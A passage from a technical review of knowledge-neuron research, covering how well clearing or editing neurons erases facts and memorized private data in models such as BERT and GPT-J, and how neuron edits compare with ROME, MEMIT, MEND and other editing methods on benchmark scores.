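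BERT did better on citizenship and work location, and it kept much of that ability after clearing. Its perplexity was then 38.3 on citizenship, far below the 149.5 for the other relations, and 140 on work location, close to the 151.9 for the others. This comparison is rough because relations differ in how many plausible answers they have, but neither result looks like a complete loss of information.

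Perplexity can also double without the model losing its knowledge of individual people. The neurons that recur across most birthplace facts may help BERT produce the names of cities in general. If clearing them halved the probability of every city, perplexity on place of birth would double, but BERT would still rank the cities in the same order. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues would have needed to check whether BERT still preferred the true birthplace to other cities. They also report no comparison with clearing 20 random neurons.

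The small perplexity increases for other relations are averages, so they could hide much larger increases for a few of them. If the 33 remaining relations count equally, the 10.1% rise after erasing work location could come from four related relations whose perplexity more than doubled, with no change in the other 29.

### Three meanings of "erased"

Researchers use "erasing" for at least three outcomes. The weakest is a lower probability for the answer. An edit that halves that probability doubles the perplexity, but the answer may still be the model's top prediction.

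A stronger outcome is that the correct answer drops out of the top ranks. If the model ranks 50 other cities above someone's true birthplace, an ordinary user will not see it, but someone who can collect 100 guesses from the model still will.

Erasure is most complete when nobody can recover the answer from the model, whether by rephrasing the question, training the model a little further or examining its internal states. Tests can support a claim of complete erasure but can't prove it, because a better recovery method might still succeed. A model that never saw the information is a useful benchmark, because its accuracy shows how well a model can guess without it.

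Dai and colleagues' perplexities measure only the first outcome. Researchers need the answer's rank to measure the second, and they need to try to recover the answer to test the third.

### Phone numbers in BERT

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base further on publicly released emails from the energy company Enron, then tried to remove phone numbers, names and sentences that it had memorized. These are mostly strings of text, not facts in ParaRel's sense. They measured ranks and included a model that had never seen the emails.

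Wu and colleagues' method, DEPN, scores neurons by integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues do, but combines the gradients for all the tokens of a private text instead of using a single answer word. It then counts how many texts each neuron scores highly for and sets the activations of the neurons with the highest counts to zero. For 20 phone numbers, they cleared 200 neurons.

They measured the result by exposure, which is calculated from the true number's rank among all possible numbers:

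exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the true number)

Exposure rises by 1 each time the rank halves. Random ranking would give an average of about 1.4.

| Model | Exposure of the 20 numbers | Perplexity on held-out emails |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 25.23 |
| Trained on the emails | 15.74 | 3.07 |
| Trained, then 200 neurons cleared | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 5.43 |

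Clearing the neurons moved a typical number about 62 times further down the list. With ten million possible numbers, that would take it from around rank 180 to around rank 11,400, still almost 300 times higher than the model that never saw the emails would rank it. Clearing therefore made the numbers harder to extract but did not remove all trace of them.

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can memorize, protected the numbers much better, but it took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training and made the model worse at predicting emails. Finding and clearing the neurons took 2.4% of the ordinary training time, so it could be worthwhile for a leak found after training.

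Much of the benefit did not depend on choosing the right neurons. Wu and colleagues separately compared three ways of selecting neurons, clearing the same number each time and starting from a slightly different exposure of 15.54.

| How the neurons were selected | Exposure after clearing |
|---|---|
| DEPN's score | 9.78 |
| Dai and colleagues' attribution score | 10.75 |
| At random | 12.48 |

Clearing random neurons produced just over half the reduction that DEPN did. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. A memorized number may rank so high only because many activations have exactly the right values, in which case almost any disturbance would lower its rank.

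The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. For phone numbers that followed "Contact me at" in the training emails, exposure with that prompt fell from 12.52 to 9.77. With "My phone number is" it fell only from 13.41 to 12.96, and with "You can call me at" from 13.04 to 12.84. Wu and colleagues call the method robust because exposure fell for all six prompts they tried, but the numbers remained almost as exposed as before with these last two.

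Erasing a whole relation means erasing many items at once, and DEPN was much weaker at that. When Wu and colleagues cleared 2,000 neurons to erase 1,000 phone numbers, average exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity on held-out emails rose from 3.07 to 3.81. Results for 20 numbers were better in a larger model, BERT-large, where clearing 400 neurons reduced exposure from 18.10 to 7.63.

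The other kinds of private text changed less clearly. Perplexity on 100 memorized sentences rose from 2.30 to 3.67, still far below the 10.05 for the model that never saw them. Wu and colleagues report average reciprocal ranks above 1 for names, which their formula cannot produce, so it's hard to tell how much the results for names improved.

### Do the methods find the right neurons?

Clearing may fail because a method picks the wrong neurons, or because no small group of neurons holds the information. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two benchmarks, both using memorized text, that help to separate these explanations.

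For the first benchmark, the researchers planted information in known neurons. They took 156 sentences that the models had not seen in training, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of a model's MLP output vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether a localization method could find the neurons these vectors belonged to.

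The second benchmark uses passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, such as quotations, poems and software licences. Nobody knows which neurons hold these passages, so the researchers cleared the neurons a method selected and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly, and they also checked the other memorized passages. They argue that clearing is a stricter test of location than gradient-based editing, which can succeed even when it changes the wrong part of the model.

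The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. For the first column, the researchers planted each sentence in 0.1% of the output vectors, and every method selected 0.1% of the neurons in each layer. For the other two columns, they cleared 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
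|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 48.5% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Size of the neuron's contribution | 34.0% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

Integrated gradients, the basis of Dai and colleagues' score, did far better than chance but missed about 70% of the planted neurons, and 86% in GPT2-XL. Some of the planted neurons may have contributed nothing to the memory, so a method could miss them without being wrong. But this can't fully explain the misses, because Hard Concrete found more than three times as many planted neurons in GPT2-XL.

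Hard Concrete and Slimming come from network pruning, which makes models smaller by removing parts they can do without. Both learn a setting for every neuron at the same time, to find a small group that is enough to reproduce the passage. Chang and colleagues think these two methods do better because they consider neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. The researchers also cleared neurons one at a time and ranked them by the damage this caused. The top-ranked neurons were not the best group to clear together, the problem that the earlier two-neuron examples illustrated.

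The pruning methods erased more of the target passage but also more of the others. For instance, clearing the neurons for one postal address made GPT2-XL worse at recalling other addresses, and something similar happened with poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have failed to separate the passages, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. If it does, no choice of whole neurons could erase one passage without damaging the others.

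These experiments cleared about 1,500 neurons in GPT2-XL (0.5% per layer), far more than the 20 that Dai and colleagues cleared for a whole relation in BERT. After clearing the neurons selected by integrated gradients, the model still predicted about 59% of the target passage's tokens. It was given the correct preceding tokens each time, so it would probably go wrong sooner if it wrote the passage by itself.

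The location of the cleared neurons also matters. When the researchers used the same scores to clear the same total number of neurons in a single layer of GPT2-XL, instead of across 47 layers, they erased much less of the passage. The exception was a layer near the bottom of the model, where clearing neurons damaged all the memorized passages. Memorized text therefore seems to depend on many layers.

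Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a passage, which has one correct continuation, from knowing a fact, which a model can express in many different sentences. Their results are good evidence about how well the selection methods work, but they don't show how many neurons a fact depends on. They do suggest that a list of four neurons from integrated gradients could leave out many of the neurons involved.

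### Backup neurons

Even with a good selection method, clearing some of a fact's neurons may have little effect if others can do the same job. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) call such neurons degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can perform the same function.

In one example, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 barely changes the probability of the correct answer, and suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5 also has little effect. Suppressing all five together makes the probability fall sharply. If a developer cleared only the first two, the model could still recall the fact.

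Chen and colleagues define degeneracy with two thresholds. A group of neurons is degenerate if suppressing any part of it lowers the probability by at most a small amount, T_low, while suppressing the whole group lowers it by more than a larger amount, T_high. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets but only 45 pairs, so the researchers test only pairs. They first suppress each neuron separately and keep the ones with little effect, then suppress these two at a time.

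They found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in two multilingual models, so the duplication is not just a result of learning the same fact in several languages. A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), extends the definition to larger groups. Each group can express the fact without the others, and the model fails to express it only when all the groups are suppressed.

Dai and colleagues' method of erasing a relation is vulnerable to this because it clears only the 20 neurons that appear most often, which may include one member of a pair but not the other. Chen and colleagues point out that clearing every backup could damage other facts, because each backup may also help to express them.

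Their search covers only neurons that attribution selected, so clearing a fact's entire list would remove both neurons in every pair they found. The greater danger is backup neurons that single-neuron attribution misses.

A degenerate pair also doesn't have to contain two copies of the fact. For example, the correct answer's logit might be 5 higher than its only rival's, with two neurons each adding 3 to that lead.

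| Neurons suppressed | Lead over the rival | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.99 |
| One | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | −1 | 0.27 |

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, this pair counts as degenerate. But the two neurons only add to the same total, and each might do something as general as making city names more likely. The pair fits the pattern because the probability barely changes while the answer's lead is large. Either way, an editor has to clear both neurons to change the answer.

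Chen and colleagues used these neurons' average activation to tell true statements from false ones, but did not test whether clearing the neurons erases facts permanently. In BERT, their method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.460 to 0.535. The activations thus carry some information about whether an answer is right, but this is weak evidence about how many facts have backups.

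### Clearing neurons or changing single weights?

Clearing a neuron's output vector, which contains hundreds or thousands of weights, removes everything the neuron contributes, not only its part in the unwanted fact. Methods that change individual weights can be more selective. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) compares both approaches on memorized text, using Pythia and a set of small models built for the purpose. Both could preserve the models' perplexity, but the weight-based methods were much better at removing memorized text, which the researchers attribute to the finer control these methods allow.

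*The Knowledge Microscope* reports a similar advantage for facts. The researchers invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, and wrote six questions for each. They trained Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove them either by clearing the output vectors of selected neurons or with FeatureErase, which uses sparse autoencoder features to choose which MLP weights to set to zero.

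| Approximate share of questions | Neurons cleared | FeatureErase |
|---|---|---|
| Original private question no longer answered | 65% | 80% |
| Reworded private question no longer answered | 25% | 70% |
| Unrelated question answered correctly | 20% | 70% |

After neuron clearing, the models still answered about three quarters of the reworded private questions. The low score on unrelated questions is harder to interpret without knowing the models' accuracy before the edit, but FeatureErase did much better on the same measure. Unlike the phone numbers in DEPN, these facts could be asked about in several ways, so the experiment is closer to what Dai and colleagues attempted. The experiment does not include removal by fine-tuning.

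Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, asked whether such training-based removal, usually called unlearning, changes the weights that hold the information or only stops the model from giving the answer. Attribution can't settle this, because it provides no independent record of where the information is. The researchers therefore controlled where the information was stored, as Chang and colleagues had done with planted sentences, but at the level of individual weights.

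The researchers trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on articles, posts and questions about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on ordinary text could change any weight, which helped the models keep their general abilities. The researchers then tried to remove the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers of people in three groups while keeping those of the other three.

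Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers well, but they selected which weights to change very imprecisely, and the information could resurface. When Boglioni and colleagues used the known locations, even a simple gradient-based method removed the information more successfully than the best existing methods and made it harder to recover. A model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence of permanent removal, even when the method retrains the model rather than just clearing a few neurons.

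The result supports precise removal, but not by clearing whole neurons. The three groups to be forgotten used 15% of the eligible weights, scattered at random. About 85% of the weights in a typical output vector were therefore unrelated to those groups, so any method that cleared whole neurons would be imprecise in these models. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to chosen weights, so a developer who wants to erase someone's birthplace from an existing model has no record of where to look.

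## How do neuron edits score against other editing methods?

Dai and colleagues got BERT to give the chosen new answer in about a third of their replacement edits, but they compared this rate only with the rate for edits to random neurons. Both Meng and colleagues and Yao and colleagues later compared neuron edits with other editing methods on larger models. Neuron edits scored far below the best methods on reliability in every test.

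### The other methods

The comparisons include six other editing methods. ROME and MEMIT rewrite MLP output weights. Fine-tuning here trains a single layer further on the new statement, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how much any one weight can change. KE and MEND each use a second network, trained in advance, to turn a requested edit into a weight change.

SERAC stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. It uses a classifier to check whether a question concerns one of the edits. If so, a small second model answers in place of the original.

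Results for fine-tuning are easy to mix up because papers use the label FT-L in two ways. Yao and colleagues use it for fine-tuning one layer with no limit on the weights. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the constrained version.

### GPT-2 XL: slightly better than no edit

Meng and colleagues tested the methods on 7,500 CounterFact records. The table's first two columns give the share of prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The third gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true answer remained more probable than the new one. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these three, so it is low if any of them is low.

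| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects | Combined score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Neuron edit | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 621.9 | 41.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
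| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |

Neuron edits had a success rate of 28.7%, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. The old answer was ahead in the other 77.8% of cases before editing. Neuron editing produced a net reversal in only about one in twelve of those, while ROME reversed practically all of them.

Neuron edits also changed the answers' probabilities only slightly. Before editing, the old answer's probability was on average 4.8 percentage points higher than the new answer's. After a neuron edit, it was still 3.4 points higher, whereas after a ROME edit, the new answer's probability was 97.9 points higher.

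Neuron edits also did more unintended damage to GPT-2 XL than ROME did. The score on similar subjects fell by 5.2 points, compared with 2.7 for ROME. Fluency dropped more than with any other method in the table, meaning that the model's text became more repetitive. The text also agreed with the new fact slightly less than before the edit.

### T5-XL and GPT-J

Yao and colleagues used two models, T5-XL and GPT-J. T5-XL has 3 billion parameters, with an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and only a decoder. An edit counted as reliable only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. The next two tables give reliability, generalization and locality in percent, first on zsRE and then on CounterFact.

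| zsRE | T5-XL reliability | T5-XL generalization | T5-XL locality | GPT-J reliability | GPT-J generalization | GPT-J locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron edit | 22.51 | 22.70 | 16.43 | 11.34 | 9.40 | 90.03 |
| ROME | – | – | – | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 |
| MEMIT | – | – | – | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 |
| MEND | 78.80 | 89.80 | 98.45 | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 |
| SERAC | 99.80 | 99.66 | 98.13 | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 |
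| Fine-tuning, unconstrained | 20.71 | 19.68 | 89.01 | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 |
| KE | 3.00 | 5.40 | 96.43 | 6.60 | 7.80 | 94.18 |

| CounterFact | T5-XL reliability | T5-XL generalization | T5-XL locality | GPT-J reliability | GPT-J generalization | GPT-J locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron edit | 47.86 | 46.78 | 57.10 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 58.28 |
| ROME | – | – | – | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
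| MEMIT | – | – | – | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |
| MEND | 81.40 | 93.40 | 91.58 | 73.80 | 74.20 | 93.75 |
| SERAC | 99.89 | 98.71 | 99.93 | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 |
| Fine-tuning, unconstrained | 33.57 | 23.54 | 72.72 | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| KE | 1.00 | 1.40 | 96.28 | 13.40 | 11.00 | 94.38 |

ROME and MEMIT have no scores for T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, because the researchers found them suitable only for decoder-only models. Neuron editing can be used on both types.

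### Reading the three measures together

KE produced the new answer in at most 13.4% of cases, so its high locality means little. It scored above 94% in all four locality tests, compared with 16% to 90% for the neuron edits, but an editor that did nothing would score 100%.

Fine-tuning GPT-J on CounterFact has the opposite problem. The edited model almost always gave the new answer, including to reworded prompts, but it kept only 1% of its answers about other subjects. A model that gave the new answer to every question would score similarly.

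An ordinary average of the three measures hides such failures. On CounterFact with GPT-J, fine-tuning averages 66 and KE 40, but their harmonic means are 3 and 17. The harmonic mean is 2 for neuron edits and 93 for ROME. Harmonic means should still be compared with an unedited model's score, which was 30.5 for GPT-2 XL in the earlier comparison.

The neuron edits failed in different ways in different tests. On zsRE with GPT-J, they left 90% of the unrelated answers unchanged but rarely produced the new answer, so many of them probably had little effect. With T5-XL on the same dataset, they changed 84% of the unrelated answers but produced the new answer only 22.5% of the time. They did worst with GPT-J on CounterFact, where they changed about 42% of the answers about similar subjects and under 2% of the edits succeeded.

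The best result was on CounterFact with T5-XL, where nearly half the edits worked. Doubling activations, one of the two operations the researchers describe, is unlikely to have produced the new answer so often, so at least on T5-XL, they must have written something about the new answer into the weights.

Yao and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models already gave the new answers. KE's scores give a rough estimate of this because KE changed the models so little. Its reliability on T5-XL was 3% or less, so most of the neuron edits' successes on that model probably came from the edits. On zsRE with GPT-J, KE scored 6.60% and neuron edits scored 11.34%, so the neuron edits may have added only a few points to the unedited model's score.

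### Why the two comparisons don't line up

In the two CounterFact comparisons, neuron edits had a success rate of 28.7% on GPT-2 XL (Meng and colleagues) and 1.66% on GPT-J (Yao and colleagues). These rates aren't directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues used the top-answer test, which is stricter than the pairwise test Meng and colleagues used.

The side-effect measures also differ in their baselines. On GPT-2 XL, the neuron edits score 72.9% on similar subjects, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model. On GPT-J, they score 58.28% on locality, where any unedited model scores 100%.

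Comparisons between methods within each table are safer, and they lead to the same conclusion in both studies. The studies are not fully independent, though, because Yao and colleagues followed Meng and colleagues' implementation of neuron editing.

### Llama 2 and the cost of an edit

Wang and colleagues built a toolkit that runs many editing methods through one interface, and used it to test the methods on zsRE with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Many of these researchers also worked on the T5-XL and GPT-J comparison.

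| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron edit | 28.95 | 28.43 | 65.43 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 |
| SERAC | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 |

GRACE stores replacement internal states in a codebook and retrieves them when a matching prompt appears. It scored well on reliability (giving the new answer to edited prompts) and locality (leaving unrelated answers alone), but those two measures are not enough by themselves, because it almost never gave the new answer when the question was reworded.

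Yao and colleagues say that neuron editing performs acceptably in smaller models and poorly in larger ones. But the decline with size isn't steady, since neuron edits on zsRE were more reliable on Llama 2 than on the smaller T5-XL and GPT-J. Differences in architecture or set-up could matter more than the number of parameters.

Neuron edits can also be slower than other methods. Ten edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 426 seconds, compared with 188 for ROME, 169 for MEMIT and 6 for MEND. On GPT-J, ten neuron edits took 174 seconds on zsRE, compared with 183 for ROME, and 225 seconds on CounterFact, compared with 147 for ROME.

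These times leave out preparation, where neuron editing has an advantage. ROME and MEMIT first need statistics about the model's activations, which can take hours or days to collect. MEND needed more than 7 hours of training for zsRE, and SERAC more than 36 hours on three V100 graphics processors. Neuron editing needs neither the statistics nor the training, so if its edits were reliable, it would suit someone who wants to make a few changes to a model not yet prepared for editing.

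### Why are the scores so low?

Meng et al. and Yao et al. both ran neuron edits with default settings. Neither team varied the edits' strength, layer or token position, or checked whether the software worked as well on their models as on BERT. The explanations below are therefore untested for neuron edits, although some have indirect evidence for or against them.

Dai and colleagues designed the method for one-word blanks in BERT. Both comparisons relied on *knowledge neurons*, a replication whose documentation lists BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and the GPT-Neo models as supported. It does not list GPT-2 XL, GPT-J or T5-XL, so the researchers must have adapted the replication further.

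The replication's developers checked it by reproducing the suppression and amplification results on BERT. They report no such check for replacing facts, and they still planned to find a good dataset for GPT-style models. The documentation of *knowledge neurons* describes the edit as replacing a neuron's output weights with the new answer's embedding, while Meng and colleagues describe it as adding scaled embeddings to the existing weights.

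Answers of several tokens are also difficult, because an edit that writes a single embedding can represent only one token. It cannot specify "Horacio" followed by "Coppola", and pushes the model towards the same token at both positions.

Neuron selection may also have been worse. The original filter works by comparing several wordings of a fact, but a CounterFact record has only one prompt for making the edit and reserves its two rewordings for testing. If the procedure received only that prompt, the filter could not have worked as designed.

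The running times suggest that this, or something close to it, happened. With the nine prompts and 20 steps in Dai and colleagues' timing example, finding the neurons in GPT-J's 28 layers would take 5,040 runs of the model. At about 17 seconds per zsRE edit, that would be roughly 290 runs per second, faster than the estimated 160 for BERT, which is about one fiftieth the size. With one prompt, the rate would be about 32 per second, which is more believable. However, a missing filter would explain side effects better than it would explain low reliability, because editing more neurons should usually push the model harder towards the new answer.

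The formula uses fixed weights of 1 and 8, which were set for BERT, and the effect of an edit depends on how active the selected neurons are. The method does not check whether the new answer has become more probable than the others.

Unlike neuron edits, several competing methods check during editing whether the model gives the new answer. Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning continues until the loss reaches 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of about 97% for a one-token answer, or until it runs out of steps. ROME searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer before it changes any weights. High scores on the edited prompt are therefore partly built into these methods, which is probably the best explanation for why they are more reliable than neuron edits. Checking doesn't guarantee success, since fine-tuning scored only 54.70% on zsRE with GPT-J.

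The formula also assumes that adding a token's embedding to the running state makes that token more likely. This works best in models such as BERT and GPT-2, which use the same embeddings to read tokens and to score possible answers. GPT-J scores answers with a separate set of vectors, so adding the embedding it uses for reading might barely make the new answer more likely. But Llama 2 also has two sets, and neuron edits reached 28.95% there, so the separate vectors can't be the whole explanation.

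**The wrong layer or token.** In GPT-style models, the replication selects neurons at the prompt's last token, whereas ROME works best at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues compared token positions for ROME but not for neuron edits.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned attention weights in layer 33, where information passes to the end of the prompt. The edited model could repeat that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. Editing in the wrong place therefore mainly kept the change from carrying over to other prompts.

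Neuron edits have a different problem: they usually fail on the edited prompt itself. Their reliability and generalization are also within two percentage points of each other in all six tests reported above. If a poor choice of location were the main cause, we would expect edits to often work on the original wording but fail on others. Hase and colleagues also found that ROME succeeds at almost every GPT-J layer they tried, so the layer is a weak explanation for low reliability, though this finding doesn't show whether the token position matters.

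Meng and colleagues used 50 CounterFact records to choose the layer and weight limits for fine-tuning, and they trained special versions of KE and MEND for the benchmark. They made no comparable adjustment to neuron editing. Tuning its update strength might have raised its scores, but possibly also reduced locality. Later neuron-level methods optimize the change itself.

These results are good evidence that the standard neuron edit, with its default settings, is a poor way to change facts in these models, but weaker evidence about how well the best possible edit to the same neurons could work.

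### How good are the leading methods?

ROME gets near-perfect scores on some models but not all. Yao and colleagues also tested it on two larger models, OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Method and model | zsRE reliability | zsRE generalization | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, OPT-13B | 22.23 | 6.08 | 36.85 | 2.86 |
| MEMIT, OPT-13B | 7.95 | 2.87 | 4.95 | 0.36 |
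| ROME, GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.34 | 95.49 | 99.80 | 85.45 |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX-20B | 77.30 | 71.44 | 87.22 | 70.26 |

Both methods have to invert a matrix of activation statistics, and the researchers found that OPT-13B's matrix has no inverse. A single neuron that stayed inactive throughout the sampled text would be enough to cause this, by filling a row of the matrix with zeros. An approximate solution did not fix the edits. Model size is not the cause, since ROME worked well on the larger of the two models. Neuron editing doesn't use this matrix, so it avoids this failure, but the comparison doesn't include neuron edits on OPT-13B.

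The way researchers score answers is a more general reason for caution. Yang and colleagues wanted to find out why edited models did so much worse when they answered freely. They edited Llama-3-8b with several methods, using 3,000 questions from their QAEdit dataset, and changed the scoring one part at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the ROME scores come from a refined version that corrects an inconsistency in how the original computes its keys.

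| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scoring | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Put task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The last change had the largest effect because it exposed what the edited models wrote after the correct answer. Some kept repeating the answer, and others contradicted it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A contradiction is clearly a failure, but repetition after a correct answer suggests that the edit changed the fact and also damaged the model's ability to stop.

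ROME's reliability fell less on the older datasets. On Llama-3-8b, it dropped from 99.6% to 82.0% on zsRE and from 99.9% to 87.7% on CounterFact. GRACE's reliability, which had been almost perfect, dropped to 3.6% on zsRE and 0.8% on CounterFact.

Yang and colleagues did not test neuron edits, but they found that ROME still reached 74.1% on zsRE under free generation with the chat version of Llama-2-7b. Neuron edits reached only 28.95% with the standard version, in a benchmark that used more lenient scoring. The two models differ slightly, but even if stricter scoring left the neuron edits' score unchanged, ROME's score would have to fall much further to change the ranking.

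Repeated editing is a harder test for the leading methods. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, models edited with ROME answered at most 0.1% of the edited questions correctly in free generation, and those edited with MEMIT at most 0.2%. FT-M did best, with 22.9% to 53.1% depending on the model. Yao and colleagues had already found that ROME performed well after 10 successive edits but got worse by 100. ROME's high scores therefore apply to a model that is reset after each edit.

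### Neuron edits in recent benchmarks

Recent comparisons often leave out neuron edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) compares its method with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) uses the same three and PRUNE, which limits the damage from long series of edits.

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, and includes neuron edits as a baseline alongside ROME and constrained fine-tuning. Its benchmark tests both the edited facts and facts that should follow from them. For example, if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the benchmark also tests the model on her husband's nationality.

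Their rules come from patterns in a knowledge graph, so some of these consequences are likely but not certain. Married people often share a citizenship but don't have to, so a model that keeps the husband British is not necessarily inconsistent.

The benchmark also uses a strict measure, exact match. On directly edited facts, ROME's answers matched the expected text in at most 7.6% of cases on one dataset and never on the other. These figures can't be compared with the reliability scores above, because exact match gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues also tested only GPT-2 models, so their results can't show whether neuron edits would do better or worse on newer models. The largest model they used was GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues had tested in 2022.

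## Do the edits hold when the question is reworded?

In the benchmarks, neuron edits scored almost the same on reworded prompts as on the edited prompt, while ROME scored somewhat lower on reworded prompts, especially on CounterFact. On zsRE with T5-XL, Yao and colleagues measured 22.51% reliability (on the edited prompt) and 22.70% generalization (on reworded prompts) for neuron edits. These averages suggest that neuron edits rarely work, but they don't establish that the edits that do work also hold when the question is reworded.

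### What two equal averages can hide

The generalization score includes successes on reworded prompts even when the edit failed on the original prompt. The two success rates, 22.51% and 22.70%, could therefore come from the same facts or from entirely different ones. If success on the two prompts were independent, only about 5% of the edits would work on both.

ROME's scores are much clearer evidence that edits hold when the question is reworded. On zsRE with GPT-J, it failed on 0.82% of the edited prompts and 5.10% of the reworded ones. Even if different edits failed in each case, at least 94% worked on both.

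The unedited model's answers can also narrow the gap between the two averages. In Meng and colleagues' test, the unedited GPT-2 XL already passed slightly more often on the reworded prompts than on the prompts used for the edits, so subtracting its scores changes the comparison.

| Gain over the unedited GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron edit | 6.5 points | 3.3 points | 51% |
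| ROME | 77.8 points | 71.7 points | 92% |

By this calculation, neuron edits lost about half of their small effect when the wording changed, although their raw scores of 28.7% and 28.0% are nearly equal.

The rewordings may also have been too easy. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often make them by back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back. This usually changes only a few words.

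### The neurons have to fire

A neuron edit acts in proportion to the neuron's activation, so it does nothing when a rewording leaves the neuron inactive. Even a partial drop in activation can make the edit fail, as in the earlier invented example where the answer changed from "Cork" to "Belfast".

Dai and colleagues' web-text experiment gives some reason to expect BERT's knowledge neurons to fire on new wordings. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts containing both the subject and the answer, 0.019 on texts collected for the subject alone, and −0.018 on random prompts.

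But the blank replaced the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, so a neuron that responds whenever a city name is missing would produce a similar gap. The individual examples are some evidence against this explanation, because the blank replaces the answer in all of them.

| Text | Average activation |
|---|---|
| A sentence giving Shanghai as Cao Yunding's birthplace | 3.58 |
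| A profile that lists Shanghai as his place of birth | 2.73 |
| A report of a red card for Cao Yunding of the club Shanghai Shenhua | −0.30 |
| A sentence placing Kuwait in Western Asia | 6.27 |
| A sentence about Noor Asia, a distribution company in Kuwait | −0.59 |

The neurons for the footballer Cao Yunding's birthplace are inactive when "Shanghai" is part of his club's name. They fire on both texts that state where he was born, but about a quarter less strongly on the second. These are the two most activating texts that Dai and colleagues found for the fact, so other ways of stating it probably activate the neurons less. The average of 0.485 doesn't measure how much less, because many texts that contain both names don't state the fact.

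Niu and colleagues checked this more directly on BERT. They counted how many neurons per fact passed the prompt-sharing filter at its starting threshold of 70%, and recorded how far they had to move the threshold to get between two and five neurons.

| Relation | Neurons per fact at 70% | Average final threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work | 0.17 | 52% |
| Native language | 0.20 | 66% |
| Occupation | 1.29 | 61% |
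| Employer | 1.49 | 66% |
| Religion | 2.01 | 69% |
| Instrument played | 10.46 | 81% |

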